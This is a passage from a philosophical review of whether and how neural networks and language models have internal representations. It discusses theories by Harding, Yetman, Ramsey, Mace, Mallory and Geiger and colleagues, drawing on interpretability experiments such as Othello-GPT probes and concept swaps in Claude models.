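*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, identifies two difficulties in applying these theories to language models. First, the models have no direct contact with most of what they seem to represent, because they learn from text that people wrote. Second, it isn't clear that training is the right kind of selection process to give a state a function. According to the abstract, existing theories are unlikely to apply unchanged, but modified versions might.

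Indirect contact matters less for some contents than for others. A model has text as input, so it can be in contact with the length of a line or with whether a noun is singular or plural, but its connection with Paris depends on what people have written about the city. Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that even in cases like Paris, language models have content of their own without sensors or a body, according to *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon's introduction to a special issue on representation.

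As for selection, a network's task is easier to specify than an animal's because training has an explicit objective. But Harding notes that language models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, and can also pick up new tasks from a prompt. This makes it unclear which of these processes gives a state its function.

### Yetman's case for language models

Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

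Unlike Harding's criteria, these conditions aren't tied to one task. A map of Toronto explains why its owner can get from any point in the city to any other, and Yetman wants representations in networks to be equally general.

Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because a system's success or failure depends on how it uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is accurate. A map with correct highways but incorrect side streets works for someone who drives only on highways. Someone who always holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map.

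The examples count against Harding's experimental test more than against her criterion. If the toy network's output weights were (−½, −½), it would answer −*a*. A fault that made it represent *a* wrongly would then produce the right answer, and correcting the fault would make the output worse. The test would not detect the misrepresentation because a second error cancels it. But Harding's criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the map with incorrect side streets misrepresents them.

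The main alternative to representation that Yetman considers in language models is a look-up table, which pairs stored inputs with stored outputs. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then tested it on a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. When they instead changed all the pairs but kept the relations between the colours, the model still scored 36%, though memorised pairs should have been little help.

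This suggests that the model used the structure of colour space, even though most of its answers were wrong. Yetman doesn't think behaviour can settle the matter. A driver who finds a school from an unfamiliar place may have a map, or may have tried every road or followed a rule such as "always turn right". BERT once did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, partly by checking whether they shared words. That rule fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which share all their words although neither follows from the other.

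Yetman relies on probes and interventions, mainly those on Othello-GPT, and concludes that representations drive some of what language models do. The argument against look-up tables is convincing, but the models could be using something that is neither a look-up table nor a representation.

### Only a causal mediator?

A state could connect input with output without representing anything. William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state must meet a "job description" to count as a representation, meaning that its function in the system must recognisably be to represent. He later complained that researchers call any internal cause of a network's output a representation. In a passage that Yetman quotes, Ramsey wrote that the representational theory of mind was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

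John Krakauer and Ramsey raise a similar objection to *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024), which sets out four kinds of evidence: a neural response should be sensitive to a feature, specific to it, unaffected by other features, and used by the brain downstream. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary of the objection, describing the response as a mere "causal mediator" would explain and predict just as much as calling it a representation. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* makes the same criticism of Pohl and colleagues but accepts that cognitive representations exist at higher levels of analysis.

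A doorbell wire shows why the objection is serious. Current in the wire carries information about whether someone is pressing the button, and cutting the wire stops the bell from working. A short circuit can make the bell ring when nobody is there, and removing the stray current corrects the mistake. The wire passes all three of Harding's tests, but it seems unnecessary to say that it represents a visitor.

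One reply is to accept this result, since Harding says she is concerned with a fairly thin sense of representation, which can include very simple cases. But then we learn less about a network when a pattern passes the tests than the word "representation" suggests.

Krakauer and Ramsey would ask for more evidence about how later, higher-level computations use the state. Some experiments on networks provide it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model answered one question with a different language and another with a French author. Editing one square in Othello-GPT changes which moves are legal in a way that depends on the rest of the board. In both cases the network combines the state with other information, so the effect depends on the question or the position. A steering vector that merely makes a model refuse more often is closer to the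 doorbell wire, which has only one effect.

Other replies defend the value of talking about representation. Many things between an object and a brain cell covary with the cell's activity, including light at the eye and signals in the optic nerve. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that calling the activity a representation of the object justifies neuroscientists in focusing on the object and leaving out the intermediate causes. Similarly, a state in layer 10 of a network may depend on layer 9 at least as closely as on whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

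In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that philosophers should ask how the notion of representation helps science before they try to define it. An engineer who treats voltages as 1s and 0s can use logic to model the circuit's causal structure. Researchers can likewise use the rules of Othello to model what happens inside Othello-GPT. This account explains well why talk of representations is useful, but anyone who accepts it must also grant much of the objection, because such talk could help us understand a doorbell too.

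### Which pattern, and how to recognise it again

The tests assume that we know which pattern we are testing. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that neuroscientists often don't. When a neuron responds to a stimulus, the vehicle (the pattern that carries the information) could be its individual spikes, a sequence of spikes or its average firing rate. To show that a vehicle is real and not an artefact of one method, researchers have to find the same pattern again at other times, in other brains and with other tools. But two patterns are always similar in some respects and different in others, and researchers don't agree on which respects matter.

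In a later essay, *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace separates two problems. First, a vehicle's boundaries may be unclear. If researchers add a few neurons to a group that seems to store a memory, they may have described the same vehicle better or picked out a different one. Second, a memory's vehicle might be molecules, the connections between neurons or groups of cells, and an experiment on a brain can't change one of these while holding the others constant.

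Neuroscientists deal with this by ignoring detail. They average over animals, smooth spike timing and treat patterns as the same if they have similar locations and functions. Mace considers this good scientific practice but not proof that the resulting patterns exist in the brain, because averaging may discard what matters or combine several vehicles into one.

Rival candidates are much less of a problem in networks, because an experimenter can change one direction and hold everything else fixed. But the boundaries of a vehicle can be unclear even when we know every activation and weight. In the earlier example of a layer with activations (s + n, n), where s is a signal and n is noise, a change in s moves the activations along (1, 0). One later neuron might read the signal with weights (1, −1), and another might add the two activations, which means reading along (1, 1). Any of these three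 directions could arguably be called the vehicle of s. We can choose between the two reading directions by saying which neuron's behaviour we want to explain, but this is harder in a real layer, where thousands of neurons read the activations.

Recognising the same vehicle in another network is also difficult, because the two networks' neurons don't correspond. Shea proposed in 2007 that a type of vehicle should abstract from particular weights and activations, and that different networks trained on the same task should be able to share it. It should also capture how the networks perform the task and help explain why they succeed on new examples. Distributed alignment search partly meets these conditions, because it can find a different rotation in each network and identify the variable by its role. Matching by role seems a reasonable answer to Mace for networks, provided the variable also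 predicts behaviour on new inputs.

### Several vehicles and formats at once

Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that we shouldn't expect the vehicles in a network, the things that carry content, to all be of one kind. In a transformer, both a direction and the distance between two activations can have content. Content stored in the weights also differs from content in the activations.

Distances matter because attention compares activations. Suppose one token's activations lie at angle α on a circle and another's at angle β. An attention head can compute the dot product

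(cos α, sin α)·(cos β, sin β) = cos(α − β)

which depends only on the angle between them. In Mallory's view, the relation between two activations can represent a relation between two things only if some operation makes use of it. A standard recurrent network compresses its past into one hidden state and has no operation for comparing separate activations, so distances between them can't play this role.

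Mallory also distinguishes formats of representation. Some vehicles are like names, and their relations to one another mean nothing. For example, two words with neighbouring numbers in a model's vocabulary need not have similar meanings. In an analogue format, the vehicles are arranged like the things they represent. The format is structural if the network also uses that arrangement in its computations.

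By this standard, an orderly shape in activation space isn't enough. The circle for the days of the week follows their order, but Llama-3.1-8B appears to add days by other means, so its arithmetic gives no evidence that the circle is a structural representation. The evidence is stronger for the line-length curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because attention heads align and compare them to determine how much space is left.

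### Vehicles that only an operation picks out

Shea suggested that a vehicle in a network could be a set of points in activation space. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that does the same task as their equality network, but for which even this is too concrete. One part of the circuit, D₁, registers whether the first pair of inputs matches, but no other part uses D₁. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

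The usual algorithm for this task checks each pair and then compares the results. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, the experimenter has to both set D₁ to "true" and replace the rule for D₂ with one that checks only whether the second pair matches.

| First pair | Second pair | Normal answer | After changing only D₁ | After changing D₁ and the rule for D₂ | Algorithm's prediction |
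|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Not alike | Not alike | Alike | Alike |
| Different | Different | Alike | Alike | Not alike | Not alike |

The full operation gives the predicted answer every time. Geiger and colleagues conclude that if anything in this circuit represents "the first pair matches", we can identify it only by the operation that puts the circuit into that state. They accept that the circuit does, in a sense, represent this, because its behaviour under the operation fits the content.

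Harding's experimental test would probably give a different result. The output only copies D₂, so a linear probe plausibly stands in for how the circuit reads its own states. If matching and differing pairs are equally common and independent, D₂ by itself carries no information about the first pair, and a linear probe would rely on D₁. Removing the information in D₁ has no effect, so the circuit doesn't use it. This result seems better, because making the circuit follow the algorithm requires replacing part of the circuit.

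Geiger and colleagues can explain why many people would agree. They expect an algorithm to predict behaviour on new inputs only if its vehicles are already part of how the system works, and this operation changes the circuit's rules.

### What perfect access settles

Geiger and colleagues imagine scientists who can record and alter any activity in a brain with unlimited precision. Researchers already have nearly this kind of access to artificial networks, limited mainly by the amount of computation required.

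Such access lets researchers settle many questions that brain research can't. They can run a network again on exactly the same input with one component changed, which Yetman compares to having a time machine. They can also find out whether two components are each enough to produce a behaviour by removing them one at a time and then together. Anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment.

Access to a network's activity doesn't tell us which description of it to prefer. The same measurements can fit a simple algorithm that makes errors or a complicated one that doesn't. They also don't determine whether a state that tracks the word "France" represents the country or how people write about it.

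On some theories, whether a pattern is a representation also depends on facts outside the network. Two networks could have identical weights, one through training and the other by chance from a random number generator. Every probe and intervention would give the same result in both. On a causal-role theory, their internal states would have the same content as long as their inputs and outputs had the same content. For Shea and the teleosemanticists, only the trained network's states would have acquired functions through learning, so the other network might represent nothing until it had a history of its own. To apply theories that depend on history, researchers need to know how a network was trained. Training data and saved checkpoints can supply much of that information, in far more detail than biologists have for the evolution of a brain.
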